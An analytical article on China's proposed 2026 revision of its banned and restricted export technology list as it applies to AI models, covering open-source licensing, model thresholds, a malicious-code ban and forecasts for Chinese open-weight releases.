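On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology and can't export a banned one. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply to AI companies working abroad.

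| What a company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Relies on technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Offers a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service, or in a light version on users' devices | Doesn't count as exporting the model |
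| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on other machines abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |

The ministry says automatic licences would let companies export "essentially upon filing" (基本实现“即报即出”). It also promises easier terms for members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

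Publishing a model's weights would thus be easier than privately installing them for one foreign customer. This fits the government's other recent actions, though it seems odd if the aim is to keep advanced AI in China. In April the government ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The draft, too, would mainly hinder sales of unpublished technology to foreigners.

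According to Stan, a large model would be restricted if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" would be restricted at any size, and those trained on "core data" would be banned.

The computing threshold would currently apply to few Chinese models. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token would have to train on about 333 trillion tokens to reach it (10²⁶ / (6 × 50 billion)), more than 20 times as many as Moonshot used for K2. The size limit matters more because Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed it, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The top-ten condition could apply to almost any Chinese flagship model, but officials would need an accepted ranking to enforce it.

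Models that are already public would stay available, but Moonshot would need an automatic licence to publish its next flagship, because that model isn't public yet. Officials would then know about every important release in advance, and could later slow the licensing process or attach conditions.

The ban on technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI could cause more trouble for open models. The ministry warned of harm if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such technology, and they can do so most easily when a developer publishes a model's weights. GLM-5.3 can already build complete attack programs. The ban will hardly affect open models if officials apply it only to specialised hacking tools, but if they also apply it to general models with the same skill, Z.ai could be unable to publish GLM-5.3's successor.

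Until the final list takes effect, companies must register on a ministry website before exporting listed technologies, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Within a week of the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the post is accurate, registration has been quick so far, but the wording suggests that companies need the ministry's permission rather than just having to notify it.

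On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The public could comment until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final list by early December. The ministries can still change the terms for open source.

### Safety and the delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back weights in a way that could reduce the danger. Z.ai gave security partners the model before releasing its weights, so they had time to look for flaws in their own software while Z.ai could still monitor requests and block an attacker.

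The delay couldn't make the published model any safer, but it gave Z.ai a commercial advantage because no other company could host the model in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell from the length of the delay which reason mattered more. Z.ai gave security partners access first, which is some evidence that safety was a motive, but any such concern wasn't strong enough to stop it from eventually publishing the model.

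### Forecasts and what would test them

In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the frontier. But in October the state-linked account wrote that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Gradient Flow, in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but no longer assumes that companies will promptly release every new one worldwide.

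The evidence since July fits Gradient Flow's forecast best. The analysts correctly predicted new rules, but the draft restricts open source much less than the options discussed in the summer. Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing models, with short delays. If this continues, Chinese open models will remain strong in 2027, but some of the best will reach the public later or on stricter terms.

If Chinese developers stop releasing their best models, which companies stop and when would help to show why. If Moonshot kept its next flagship closed after listing its shares, while DeepSeek kept releasing its models, the reason would probably be commercial. If several companies with different owners stopped within a few weeks of each other, a government instruction would be more likely, even if nobody announced one. A company worried mainly about misuse would hold back a model with a dangerous new capability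 and keep releasing the others.

The final export list will also be informative, especially if the ministries drop the automatic licence for open source or define the malicious-code ban broadly. Once the list is final, the time between filing and approval will matter more than the wording. Approval seems to have taken less than a week for DeepSeek and MiniMax. If it took several months, the licence would no longer be automatic in practice.

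The best test of the commercial argument will come if a Chinese company builds a model clearly better than anything American companies sell. Every Chinese flagship released so far has had a stronger American competitor, so no Chinese developer has had to decide whether to give away the best model in the world.
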